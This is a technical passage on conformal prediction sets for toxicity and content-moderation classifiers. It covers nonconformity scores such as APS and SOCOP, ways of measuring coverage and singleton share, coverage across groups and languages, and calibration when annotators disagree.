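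Neither score uses the order of the severity labels, so a two-label set does not always contain neighbouring levels. If the classifier splits its probability between "not toxic" and "extreme", as it might for a sarcastic comment, the set can contain only those two labels.

APS can produce very large sets when there are many labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. At 90% coverage, the average APS set from one classifier had 10.4 labels. They attribute the large sets to the hundreds of improbable categories, whose order is mostly noise. Their regularised version, RAPS, adds a penalty to the score of each label beyond a chosen rank. This cut the average to 2.11 labels with the same coverage.

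In one test, a heavy RAPS penalty on labels after the fifth eliminated all sets of more than six labels, but sets of four to six labels then contained the correct one only 83% of the time, compared with 91% without the penalty. RAPS is less useful on a four-level severity scale, which has no long tail of improbable labels.

APS works poorly with only two labels. The less likely label always has a score of 1, because the two probabilities add up to 1. In the example with 19 calibration comments, the classifier was wrong about three, so those three get a score of 1. The 18th smallest score is then 1, and every new comment gets both labels. With the same classifier, data and target, the basic score gave both labels only to comments with predicted probabilities between 0.30 and 0.70.

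A randomised form of APS avoids this by counting only a random fraction u of the label's own probability. If m is the larger of the two probabilities, the scores are u·m for the likelier label and m + u·(1 − m) for the other. Suppose the threshold is 0.90, as it would be at α = 0.1 if the classifier's probabilities were exactly right. A comment with m = 0.60 gets both labels when u is at most 0.75, or 75% of the time. A comment with m = 0.95 gets an empty set about 5% of the time. Two identical comments can therefore get sets of different sizes, which will weaken any correlation between set size and human disagreement.

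### Scores that favour singletons

Small sets on average are not the same as many singletons. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, argue that a set with two or more labels often costs extra because a person has to look at it. Their method, SOCOP, starts from the goal of minimising

P(set has more than one label) + λ·(average set size)

while keeping the target coverage. The number λ says how much size matters compared with avoiding multi-label sets.

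To turn this goal into a nonconformity score, they give probability a price, η. For each comment they look for the set with the lowest value of

(1 if the set has more than one label, otherwise 0) + λ·(number of labels) − η·(total probability of the labels)

At η = 0, the best set is empty. As η rises, labels enter the set in order of probability, and a label's score is the η at which it enters. Ordinary split conformal prediction then sets the threshold.

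For comment A with λ = 0.5, the first label enters the set at η = 1, the second and third at η = 4.44, and the fourth at η = 10. The second and third enter together because a fixed penalty of 1 applies as soon as there is a second label, and a third adds only 0.5. At λ = 0 the method returns either the top label or every label, and for very large λ it gives the same sets as the basic score.

Wang and colleagues compared SOCOP with the basic score at 95% coverage:

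| Task | Number of labels | Multi-label sets: basic | Multi-label sets: SOCOP | Average size: basic | Average size: SOCOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1,000 | 46.6% | 37.0% | 2.27 | 2.48 |
| ImageNet, ViT | 1,000 | 22.4% | 17.5% | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| Kidney cell images | 8 | 78.8% | 63.8% | 2.65 | 2.85 |
| Multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 67.5% | 58.7% | 2.43 | 2.48 |

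Empty sets were extremely rare, so as the share of multi-label sets fell, the share of single-label sets rose by 5 to 15 percentage points. The classifiers were no more certain than before. In the first row, setting λ to 0 lowered the share of multi-label sets further, to 24.9%, but the average set then had 249 labels.

SOCOP produces the same sets as the basic score when the only labels are toxic and non-toxic. In that case, for any λ above 0, both scores are always higher for a less probable label, so they rank all labels in the same order.

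### Comments with several kinds of toxicity

In multi-label classification, a comment can be both an insult and a threat, so a large set may be correct. Örnbratt (2025) studied this case in *Applying Conformal Prediction for LLM Multi-Label Text Classification*, using 159,571 Wikipedia comments with six possible labels: toxic, severe toxic, insult, obscene, threat and identity hate. About nine in ten comments have none of these, and Örnbratt added a seventh label, "non-toxic", for them. Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry (2025) published a shorter account as *Conformal LLM Multi-label Text Classification with Binary Relevance Approach*.

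Örnbratt fine-tuned BERT and ran a separate conformal predictor for each label. The calibration sizes in the thesis count only comments that carry the given label, so the guarantee limits how often a true label is missing from the set, but not how many false labels the set includes.

Örnbratt divided the data in two ways. The first used 60% for training and 15% for calibration, and the second used 20% for training and 60% for calibration. Measured coverage followed the target closely in both, for values of α from 0.001 to 0.5. Most sets had one label at each of the three values of α for which he plotted set sizes:

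| α | More training data | More calibration data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | average set smaller by 0.2 labels | some sets with all seven labels |
| 0.05 | first empty sets | no empty sets yet |
| 0.20 | many empty sets | many empty sets |

The classifiers were right about the "non-toxic" label 96 to 97% of the time, so empty sets appeared roughly when the target coverage fell below that accuracy. Örnbratt treats an empty set as a useful refusal to decide and suggests sending such comments to a person. But many of the comments with empty sets at α = 0.20 got a label at α = 0.01, so the empty sets partly reflect the choice of α. He also treats a set as uncertain if it contains both "non-toxic" and a toxic label, since no comment can be both. Such a set is the closest equivalent to a two-label set in the simpler problem. A set with "toxic", "insult" and "obscene" need not indicate uncertainty,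 since a comment can be all three.

The good coverage figures mostly reflect non-toxic comments. Örnbratt counts a comment as covered if its set contains all its true labels. The average comment has only 1.1 true labels, but toxic comments average 2.1, so their sets have more chances to miss one. Coverage for toxic comments could therefore be well below the overall figure.

Örnbratt's guarantee is weakest for rare labels. He wanted it to hold for at least 95% of the calibration sets one might draw, rather than on average over all of them, so he added √(ln(1/0.05)/(2h)) to each α, where h is the number of calibration comments with the label. In the first split, this added 0.8 percentage points for "non-toxic", which had 21,515 comments, but 15.5 points for "threat", which had only 62. However small α is, he can therefore promise to catch only about 84% of threats. The second split had 289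 threats for calibration, so the same formula adds 7.2 points.

Separate predictors also don't guarantee coverage of a comment's labels taken together. Najjar (2025) notes that a joint guarantee requires dividing α by the number of labels. With seven labels and an overall miss rate of 10%, each predictor could miss only 1.4% of the time. At that rate, even the ordinary average guarantee needs at least 69 calibration comments, and the first split has 62 threats. The threshold for "threat" would therefore be infinite, and every comment on the site would get "threat" in its set.

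## How are coverage and the share of singleton sets measured?

To evaluate prediction sets, a researcher needs labelled comments that played no part in training or calibration. In a two-class problem, each test comment then has one of four outcomes: one right label, one wrong label, both labels or no label. The usual measures all come from counting these outcomes:

- **Empirical marginal coverage:** the share of all sets that contain the correct label
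- **Singleton share:** the share of comments that get exactly one label
- **Average set size:** the total number of labels divided by the number of comments
- **Share of empty sets:** the share of comments that get no label
- **Singleton error:** the share of singleton sets whose label is wrong

The table applies them to four invented systems, each tested on 1,000 comments.

| System | One right label | One wrong label | Both labels | No label | Coverage | Singleton share | Average size | Singleton error |
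|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 100 | 300 | 0 | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 14.3% |
| B | 600 | 100 | 0 | 300 | 60% | 70% | 0.7 | 14.3% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 2.0 | – |
| D | 0 | 0 | 900 | 100 | 90% | 0% | 1.8 | – |

Coverage measures validity, which is whether the sets contain the correct label as often as they should. System C always returns both labels, so it has perfect coverage but gives a moderator no information. System D also ignores the text. It returns both labels nine times in ten and an empty set otherwise, so it meets a 90% target exactly. The singleton share measures usefulness, but it needs to be reported with coverage, because a system that labels every comment "non-toxic" has a singleton share of 100%.

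Systems A and B could be the same classifier with the basic score, using thresholds of 0.70 and just below 0.30. Comments that get both labels at the first threshold get none at the second, and all other comments get the same single label at both. If a moderator reviewed every comment that didn't get exactly one label, both systems would produce the same workload and the same 100 errors, although coverage is 90% at the first threshold and 60% at the second.

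When there are only two labels, average set size adds little to the singleton share. If no sets are empty, it equals 2 minus that share. If some are empty, it can mislead, because a system with 20% empty sets and 20% two-label sets has the same average size, 1.0, as one with only singletons. With more labels, average size and singleton share can rank methods differently. Wang and colleagues trace the idea of counting multi-label sets to a 2005 book by Vovk and others, who called the share of sets with more than one label the M-criterion, on which System B would get a perfect result.

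In research on classifiers that may decline to answer, "coverage" also means the share of cases that the classifier decides by itself, which is closer to the singleton share. A paper from that field can report 70% coverage for system A.

### Errors among the single labels

When there are no empty sets, all the misses fall on singletons, and the earlier formula for their error rate shortens to

singleton error = (1 − coverage) / singleton share

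At 90% coverage and a 70% singleton share, 0.10/0.70 = 14.3% of the single labels are wrong. That error rate rises to 20% if half the comments get a single label, and to 40% if a quarter do. A system that sends more comments to moderators at the same coverage therefore has a higher error rate among its single labels, even though it may look more cautious, because the same number of misses falls on fewer singletons.

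A site that wanted a 5% error rate among singletons, with singletons making up 70% of its sets, would need 96.5% coverage. But raising the coverage target usually lowers the singleton share, so the site would have to recalibrate, measure the share again and repeat.

A low singleton error can also come from labelling few cases. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) tested a system that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. About 90% of the 1,000 test cases were violations, so the classes were nearly as unbalanced as in Civil Comments. The tuned system was right on 96.8% of the cases it decided without review, compared with 85.9% for the untuned one. Tuning reduced the errors that escaped review from 3.8% to 0.5% of all cases. Dividing these figures by the error rates among the decided cases shows that the tuned system decided only about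 16% of cases, while the untuned one decided about 27%. Saka works for JudicialMind, a legal AI company.

### How much coverage varies by chance

A site usually draws only one calibration set, and its long-run coverage then depends on where the threshold happened to land.

The distribution of this coverage has an exact form, which Angelopoulos and Bates credit to Vovk. Replace each calibration score by the share of all comments whose true label has a lower score. If there are no ties, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share that belongs to the threshold is the coverage itself, because the sets cover exactly the comments that score no higher. Coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, and it follows a Beta distribution:

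coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = (n + 1)α rounded down

For a 90% target this gives:

| Calibration comments | Average coverage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 90.8% | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points |
| 10,000 | 90.0% | 0.3 points |

With 1,000 calibration comments, coverage usually lies between 88% and 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider that good enough for most purposes. The error rate among singleton sets varies more. If the singleton share stays at 70%, 17.1% of singleton sets are wrong at 88% coverage and 11.4% at 92%.

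The test comments also add noise. If true coverage is 90%, measuring it on 1,000 comments has a standard error of about 0.95 points, which brings the total from both sources to about 1.3 points. A single run that measures 88.5% therefore doesn't indicate a fault. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend splitting the data at random into calibration and test comments at least 100 times and averaging the results. This takes little computation because the classifier has to score each comment only once. If the average is still clearly off the target, the code probably has a mistake. A report should give the spread as well as the average, because a site that calibrates only once may get coverage that differs from the average.

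Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use the full formula, which corrects for empty sets, to estimate the singleton error before the new comments are labelled. If n comments produce s singletons and e empty sets, the estimate is (nα − e)/s. For 10,000 comments at α = 0.1, with 7,000 singletons and no empty sets, the estimate is again 14.3%. They point out that earlier papers used such formulas without allowing for chance variation in which comments end up in a fixed calibration set, so the formulas are only approximately right, and only when that set is large. The estimate also assumes that the miss rate is α, so it can't show a loss of coverage from drift.

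### What the average hides

Suppose 8% of comments are toxic and the sets cover 97% of the non-toxic comments but only 10% of the toxic ones. Overall coverage is 0.92 × 97% + 0.08 × 10% = 90%, as intended. Of every 1,000 comments, the sets miss about 100, including 72 of the 80 toxic ones.

Computing coverage separately for each true label, toxic and non-toxic, reveals this. The equally weighted average of the two figures is 53.5% here. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) calls this kind of average macro-coverage and constructs sets that guarantee it. The weights can also differ, for instance to favour rare classes, and ordinary marginal coverage is the special case in which all classes form one group. Any average can still hide a gap between classes. With equal weights, 100% coverage for one class and 80% for the other gives 90% macro-coverage, the same as 90% for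 both.

Class coverage is calculated separately for each true label, which a moderator doesn't know. If every set in the example were a singleton, the system would label about 36 comments toxic and be wrong about 28 of them. It would label about 964 non-toxic and be wrong about 72. A "toxic" label can therefore be wrong most of the time even when coverage of non-toxic comments is 97%. The error rate for singleton sets should also be reported separately for sets that contain "toxic" and sets that contain "non-toxic".

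For groups that can be identified from the text, such as comments that mention a religion, Angelopoulos and Bates report the coverage of the group where it is lowest. This minimum tends to understate coverage when groups are small. With 20 groups of 50 test comments each and a true coverage of 90% in every group, the lowest observed coverage will average about 81% by chance alone.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) examined group coverage on Civil Comments, using the randomised APS score and DistilBERT, a small language model trained to detect toxicity. With an average of 250 calibration comments per group, separate thresholds for the two classes brought group coverage closest to the target. With more than 500, the paper's own method, whose groups can depend on both the comment and its label, did better. The class thresholds did not improve with more data, because two thresholds can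 only partly correct coverage across many groups, even when they are estimated precisely.

A third way to break down coverage is by set size. Angelopoulos and Bates compute coverage separately for sets of one label, two labels and so on, then take the lowest. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, measured coverage by set size for LLaMA-13B, an early language model from Meta, on 16 exam subjects with four answer options. They split each subject's questions in half 100 times and set a coverage target of 90%. In most subjects, even the singletons contained the right answer close to 90% of the time. The model's top answer was also right less often when the set was larger, so set size followed the model's risk of error.

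Toxicity sets with two labels can't match that result. With four options, a set of two or three answers can still omit the correct one, so some errors occur in the larger sets. With two options and no empty sets, every error occurs in a singleton, because a set with both labels always includes the correct one. If overall coverage is 90%, singletons can reach 90% only if no comment gets both labels. System A's singleton coverage is 85.7%, which is 100% minus its singleton error rate. A low figure here doesn't mean that the system is badly calibrated.

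All these breakdowns approximate conditional coverage, which means reaching the target coverage for every input. No useful method can guarantee that for all data, so a researcher has to choose which groups matter. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, group inputs by the classifier's confidence and by a separate score for how trustworthy its answer is, to address cases where the classifier is confident but wrong. In toxicity classification, this would put a single label predicted with probability 0.71 in a different group from one predicted with probability 0.99.

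### Equal coverage across languages

If coverage is too low in one group, setting a separate threshold for each group can restore it, but can also make the sets much less useful to that group.

In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026), Vangala and Navya proposed a separate threshold for each language and tested the method on news topics and tweet sentiment, mostly in African languages. A single threshold for all languages met the 90% coverage target on average but covered only 77.5% of Somali texts. Separate thresholds fixed the Somali shortfall with 100 to 200 labelled examples per language.

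In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the method on gpt-6-luna, an OpenAI model that returns a probability for each option of a fixed question. The main data were 150 voice-assistant requests from the MASSIVE dataset, each in 51 languages. The model had to sort each request into one of 59 intents, such as setting an alarm. They split the requests in half 200 times, each time calibrating on one half and testing on the other, with the basic score and a 90% coverage target.

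When all 51 languages shared one threshold, coverage was below 90% in 16 of them. With a separate threshold for each language, average coverage was at least 91% in every language, but the gap between English and the language with the lowest share of singleton sets grew from 30 to 51 percentage points.

| Language | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, own threshold | Singleton share, one threshold | Singleton share, own threshold |
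|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 91% | 53% | 56% |
| Swahili | 87% | 95% | 27% | 7% |
| Javanese | 86% | 96% | 22% | 5% |
| Khmer | 84% | 94% | 30% | 8% |

Languages where the model did worse needed a higher threshold to reach the target, and a higher threshold lets more labels into every set. The average set grew to as many as 21.5 intents in these languages, compared with 3.0 in English. With a separate threshold for each language, 61% of Swahili requests went to a person although the model's top answer was correct, compared with 28% of English requests.

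The 51 points are partly a product of rounding and the score used. The interface returned probabilities with two decimals, and in one split 42 of the 51 thresholds admitted every intent with a probability of at least 0.01. A request then got a single label only if all 58 other intents rounded to zero. This probably also explains why coverage for Swahili and Javanese was well above 90%. With the randomised APS score, the lead grew only from 30 to 35 points. On XNLI, a task with three options in 15 languages, it grew from 25 to 47 points with the basic score and from 27 to 41 with APS, so the direction is consistent.

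XNLI also shows what the 90% doesn't promise. With separate thresholds, average coverage was 90%, yet 24% of the singletons in Urdu were wrong.

### Equal coverage and people's decisions

Unequal set sizes matter more if they change people's decisions. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether they do in randomised experiments with 600 paid participants, 200 for each of three tasks. Participants chose a person's occupation from a photograph (20 options) or a short biography (10 options), or recognised the emotion in a voice recording (8 options). Within each task, 50 people worked without help. Three other groups of 50 each saw one type of prediction set: conformal sets with a single threshold, conformal sets with a separate threshold for each demographic group, or sets from a non-conformal method that fixes the average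 set size. Everyone answered 50 questions after 20 practice rounds.

For each demographic group, the researchers estimated how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer compared with no help, after adjusting for question difficulty. They then divided the largest improvement by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means all groups benefited equally.

| Task and groups | Thresholds | Coverage gap | Set-size gap | Ratio of benefits |
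|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | one | 11.4 points | 0.75 labels | 1.26 |
| | one per group | 2.6 points | 3.16 labels | 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | one | 2.7 points | 0.03 labels | 1.12 |
| | one per group | 0.0 points | 0.43 labels | 1.33 |
| Recordings, by gender | one | 3.9 points | 0.07 labels | 1.01 |
| | one per group | 0.6 points | 0.71 labels | 1.28 |

In all three tasks, equalising coverage across groups made the benefits of prediction sets more uneven. A single threshold tends to cover easy groups above the target and hard groups below it. Separate thresholds give easy groups smaller sets and hard groups larger ones, and people answer better with small sets. For photographs of older people, the odds of a correct answer were 8% higher than without help under a single threshold and 9% lower under separate thresholds, though neither figure was statistically significant.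 Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set size or the share of singleton sets across groups instead of coverage.

Their data show that equal set size is not sufficient. On the biographies, the method with a fixed average size produced sets that differed by only 0.01 labels between women and men, yet its ratio of benefits was 1.34, as high as with separate thresholds. The recommendation rests on a correlation across nine combinations of task and method, and this combination is an exception.

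In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to five conformal methods and a fourth task, predicting income, using language models in place of human participants. In every task, benefits tended to be more equal when gaps in set size were smaller, but less equal when gaps in coverage were smaller. The models' answers ranked one threshold and separate thresholds in the same order as the participants' answers had, but the amounts differed greatly. For the recordings with separate thresholds, one gender benefited 79% more than the other according to the models' answers, compared with 28% more according to the participants'.

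Liu and colleagues favour a compromise that groups labels of similar difficulty and gives each group its own threshold. With only two labels, "toxic" and "non-toxic", this means either one shared threshold or one per label. Another method gave the most equal benefits on two tasks, but its sets were larger and helped less. In the extreme case, giving every comment both labels would make all sets the same size.

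The case for equal set size also depends on a person making every decision. On a forum that acts on single labels automatically and sends only two-label sets to moderators, a gap in coverage between groups leads to a gap in errors. If two groups of comments both have a singleton share of 70%, but coverage is 94% in one and 86% in the other, 8.6% of the automatic decisions are wrong in the first group and 20% in the second.

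## What does coverage mean when a comment has no single correct label?

Suppose six of ten annotators call a comment toxic. The set {toxic} contains the majority label but only 60% of the annotators' answers. "90% coverage" can therefore mean two things. Majority coverage is the share of comments whose set contains the majority label. Random-annotator coverage is the chance that the set contains a randomly drawn annotator's answer, averaged over all comments. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, call these voted and aggregated coverage. The conformal guarantee applies to whichever kind of label the calibration set contains.

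### An example in which 40% of comments are disputed

Imagine a forum where people agree completely about 60% of the comments and split 60 to 40 on the rest. If every comment got a singleton set with its majority label, majority coverage would be 100%, so no target would require a two-label set. Random-annotator coverage would be lower:

0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 60% = 84%

Reaching 90% coverage requires giving some comments both labels. A second label raises the coverage of a disputed comment from 60% to 100% and adds nothing for a unanimous one. Closing the 6-point gap therefore requires giving both labels to disputed comments that make up at least 0.06/0.4 = 15% of all comments.

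Most disputed comments would still get a single label, because the 15% of all comments that get both labels would be only three eighths of the disputed ones. The share of disputed comments that need both labels would rise with the coverage target, from none at 84% to all at 100%.

A singleton set with the majority label misses the annotators in the minority, whose share is half the disagreement score. Singleton sets can therefore reach a random-annotator coverage of 1 − α only if the average disagreement score is at most 2α. For a 90% target the limit is 0.2. The average in this example is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so singleton sets alone cannot reach the target.

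Unfiltered Civil Comments may be just within that limit. If 8% of comments are toxic, then at the agreement rates Yue and Vance measured, singleton sets containing the majority label would match a random rater about 91% of the time. A real classifier doesn't predict the majority label perfectly, so its singletons would match less often.

The effect of the calibration labels is easiest to see with a classifier that returns the exact toxic fraction of every comment. The table uses the imaginary forum, the basic score, a large calibration set and a 90% target.

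| Calibration labels | Calibration scores | q̂ | Comments with both labels | Majority coverage | Random-annotator coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 60% at 0, 40% at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| One random vote per comment | 60% at 0, 24% at 0.4, 16% at 0.6 | 0.6 | 40% | 100% | 100% |

Coverage in the second row is above the target because all disputed comments have the same pair of scores, so a single threshold gives both labels to all of them or to none. Breaking the ties at random would reduce coverage to 90% and the share of two-label sets to 15%.

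Both rows use the same classifier, comments and coverage target. Only the calibration labels differ, and they determine whether disagreement can affect the sets. However, they can't ensure that the disputed comments are the ones that get two-label sets. If the classifier were equally confident on disputed and unanimous comments, as one trained on majority labels may be, two-label sets would be equally common for both kinds. Reaching 90% coverage would then require two-label sets for 37.5% of all comments, and more than half of those comments would be unanimous.

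### Calibrating on individual votes

Stutz and colleagues measured the shortfall on a medical task, using photographs of 1,949 skin cases with 419 possible conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they found plausible in each case. The researchers converted these rankings into weights that add up to 1, counting a doctor's first choice fully, the second as a half and the third as a third. The condition with the most weight served as the voted label.

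With a coverage target of 73%, calibrating on the voted labels produced sets that covered only 62% of the doctors' weighted opinion. Some sets left out conditions that the doctors had listed, including a melanoma. Voting removes minority opinions from the calibration labels, so the threshold is too low to include them.

Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, changes only the calibration:

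1. For each of the n calibration comments, draw m labels at random, each with a probability equal to its share of the votes.
2. Compute the nonconformity score of every drawn label, which gives m·n scores.
3. Take the k-th smallest score as the threshold q̂, where k = ⌈m(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

A comment with a 7–3 vote for "toxic" and a predicted toxic probability of 0.83 contributes one score of 0.17 under majority calibration. With m = 10 sampled labels, it contributes, on average, seven scores of 0.17 and three of 0.83. The high scores from dissenting votes raise the threshold. With 19 calibration comments and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 180th smallest of 190 scores.

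On the skin cases, ten draws per case brought coverage of the doctors' opinions to 73% on average over 100 random splits. The average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. The sets also contained the voted label more often than before, so they were larger than necessary for a user who cared only about that label.

With m = 1, the method is ordinary split conformal prediction on randomly drawn votes, and random-annotator coverage is at least 1 − α. This holds even for small panels if their members were randomly sampled, because a vote drawn from four such annotators is still a random annotator's vote. A small panel distorts the disagreement score but does not bias this calibration.

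A dataset with one annotator per item therefore already has suitable labels for random-annotator coverage, although it cannot show which items are disputed. Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, used data of this kind on teachers' choice of tutoring strategy. Their classifier correctly predicted the teacher's choice 47% of the time, and with a 95% coverage target, the average prediction set contained 77% of the possible strategies. They used Monte Carlo calibration where items had several labels, and they urge researchers to collect more such data.

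### The guarantee for several draws

Drawing only one label per comment makes the threshold depend on chance. Drawing more makes coverage vary less from one calibration to the next, but it weakens the coverage guarantee. With m draws, the calibration set holds m copies of each comment while the new comment appears once, so the scores are no longer exchangeable.

Stutz and colleagues get around this by treating the draws as m separate calibration sets. Each set gives a valid p-value for a label, and using the pooled threshold is equivalent to including every label whose average p-value is greater than α. But an average of valid p-values can be small more often than a valid p-value would be. Suppose that whenever one of two p-values is below 0.2, the two add up to 0.2, and that they are otherwise equal. Each is at most 0.1 in 10% of cases, as it should be, but their average is at most 0.1 in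 20% of cases. Averaging can at most double this probability, however the p-values depend on each other, so the proven coverage is 1 − 2α, or 80% for a target of 90%.

In their experiments, coverage stayed close to 1 − α. The worst case requires one p-value to rise as the other falls, which seems unlikely when both come from the same comments. But nobody had proved a 1 − α guarantee when Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) called the discrepancy between proven and observed coverage an open problem in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*.

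One of two ways to get a stronger guarantee is to correct the averaged p-values. Stutz and colleagues set aside part of the calibration data to estimate the distribution of these p-values, then use the estimate to correct them. This guarantees coverage of (1 − α)(1 − δ), where δ is the tolerated chance that the estimate is off by more than a safety margin. The margin can be large. With 500 comments set aside and δ = 0.01, it adds 0.073 to each p-value, so at α = 0.1 a label is excluded only if its estimated p-value is at most 0.027.

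Gauthier and colleagues replace p-values with e-values. A label's e-value is its score divided by the average of all n + 1 scores. For the true label, this ratio is 1 on average, and a non-negative quantity that averages 1 reaches 1/α with probability at most α. The mean of several e-values still averages 1, even if the e-values depend on each other. The set of all labels with a mean e-value below 1/α therefore has the full 1 − α coverage guarantee.

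The drawback of e-values is that they produce larger sets. Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on 857 photographs for which at least two labels had each received 10% or more of the votes. With a 70% target, the e-value sets covered about 90% of the labels, while the p-value sets covered close to 70%. For toxicity with the basic score, e-values can be useless. In the earlier example with 19 calibration comments, the average score was 0.23. At α = 0.1, a label is excluded only if its score is at least ten times the average, but no score can exceed 1, so every comment would get both labels. Gauthier and colleagues instead used the negative logarithm of the probability, which has no upper limit.

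All these guarantees concern the votes that annotators cast. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) treats the distribution of annotators' labels as an approximation of the true distribution. The guarantees are also averages over comments, so *probly* (2026) reports a second measure, the share of items whose set holds more than 1 − α of the annotators' probability. On the imaginary forum, when 15% of comments get two-label sets, random-annotator coverage is 90%. But a quarter of all comments fail this second test at α = 0.1, because their sets cover only 60% of annotators.

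Researchers face the same choice of label when they check a classifier's probabilities directly. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) compares the probabilities with a label drawn from the annotators' votes, arguing that this is closer to what a user experiences. By that standard, a classifier that correctly predicts the majority label with a probability of 0.95 is overconfident if the vote was 7–3.

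### Predicting a range of vote shares

A credal set can show a moderator whether people are split 50 to 50 or 90 to 10, which a two-label set cannot. It is a set of possible label distributions. With two labels, it is a range for the fraction of people who label the comment toxic, such as 0.45 to 0.75.

Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024) use conformal prediction to construct credal sets in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*. They train a model to predict the vote shares and use the distance between the predicted and observed shares as the nonconformity score. The threshold comes from held-out items, as usual. If the model predicts a toxic fraction of 0.60 and the threshold is 0.15, the credal set runs from 0.45 to 0.75. If the new comment is exchangeable with the calibration comments, the credal set contains its observed toxic fraction with probability at least 1 − α.

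In principle, a credal set separates the two kinds of uncertainty. A narrow range around 0.5 indicates that people disagree, and a range from 0 to 1 indicates that the model has little information. But with two labels and the plain distance score, every range has the same width unless it is cut off at 0 or 1, so the width cannot show which comments the model has little information about. Javanmardi and colleagues also tested a model that predicts a distribution over possible vote shares, which lets the width vary between comments.

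Credal sets need many annotators per comment. Suppose every comment divides the public evenly and the model correctly predicts 0.5 each time. The observed fractions still vary because each panel is a small sample, and the range has to be wide enough to contain them 90% of the time:

| Raters per comment | Range of toxic fractions at a 90% target |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.42 to 0.58 |

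With four raters, the usual number in Civil Comments, the range is uninformative even though the model is perfect. Javanmardi and colleagues used 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. On 500 test pairs, with ten random splits, average coverage met or exceeded the target.

The guarantee applies to the observed vote share, but researchers usually want the share in the whole population. In simulations where Javanmardi and colleagues knew the true shares, the sets covered them at the target rate in almost all settings, even when each item had only one simulated vote. The threshold fell as the number of votes grew, so few raters mainly meant larger sets. A formal guarantee for the true shares requires a limit on the sampling noise. For example, with 100 raters, the observed toxic fraction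 is within about 0.1 of the true one roughly 95% of the time. To guarantee 90% coverage of the true fraction, one would calibrate for 94.7% and extend the range by about 0.1 at each end.

In *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) convert credal sets back into label sets by choosing the smallest set of labels that has a probability of at least 1 − δ under every distribution in the credal set. The label set's coverage is at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), or 90.25% if both α and δ are 0.05. With δ = 0.05, a comment would get the single label "toxic" only if its entire range of toxic fractions were at least 0.95. Ranges of 0.45 to 0.75 and 0.90 to 1 would both give two labels, even though at least nine in ten people would agree in the second case. This ties set size to disagreement much more directly than a threshold on majority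 labels does, but two-label sets would be common unless the ranges were very narrow.

Caprio and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, on the skin cases sorted into three risk levels, and on 3,000 photographs, each labeled by 50 annotators. Coverage exceeded the target on all three. The sets were usually smaller than those from an earlier way of converting credal sets into labels, but the researchers did not compare them with Monte Carlo sets.

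Caprio and colleagues also try to measure the two kinds of uncertainty. They count the lowest entropy of any distribution in the credal set as aleatoric, and the gap between the lowest and highest entropy as epistemic. In both skin cases they discuss, the credal set included full agreement on "medium risk", so the measured aleatoric uncertainty was zero. It would also be zero for a comment whose credal set allowed the fraction of people calling it toxic to be anywhere from 0.6 to 1, even if 40% of people actually disagreed with the majority. They acknowledge that researchers dispute this way of dividing uncertainty.

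### Choosing whose label to cover

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish between prescriptive and descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one belief set out in the guidelines, whatever they think themselves. In descriptive annotation, they give their own view, so the dataset works like a survey. Röttger and colleagues advise dataset creators to choose one explicitly, according to how the data will be used.

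A platform that enforces a written policy has good reason to prefer prescriptive labels, as *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends for content moderation. The platform must either remove a comment or leave it up, and users can reasonably expect the same rule to apply to everyone. Under prescriptive labeling, a dissenting vote from someone who misread the policy is a mistake, and prediction sets that included it would send clear cases to moderators unnecessarily. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) takes this approach. Its annotators applied Twitter's hateful conduct policy and had to redo a whole batch if they missed any of the hateful posts that the researchers had planted as checks.

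But annotators can still disagree when they have written rules. For the benchmark in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky under detailed guidelines and disagreed on 314 of them, mostly over rudeness, intolerance and threats. They settled 21 of these cases by discussion, and a third annotator decided the other 293. Each of those 293 labels depends on one person's reading of the policy, and someone else might have decided some of them differently. Sets calibrated on such labels cover the official decision but don't show how close it was.

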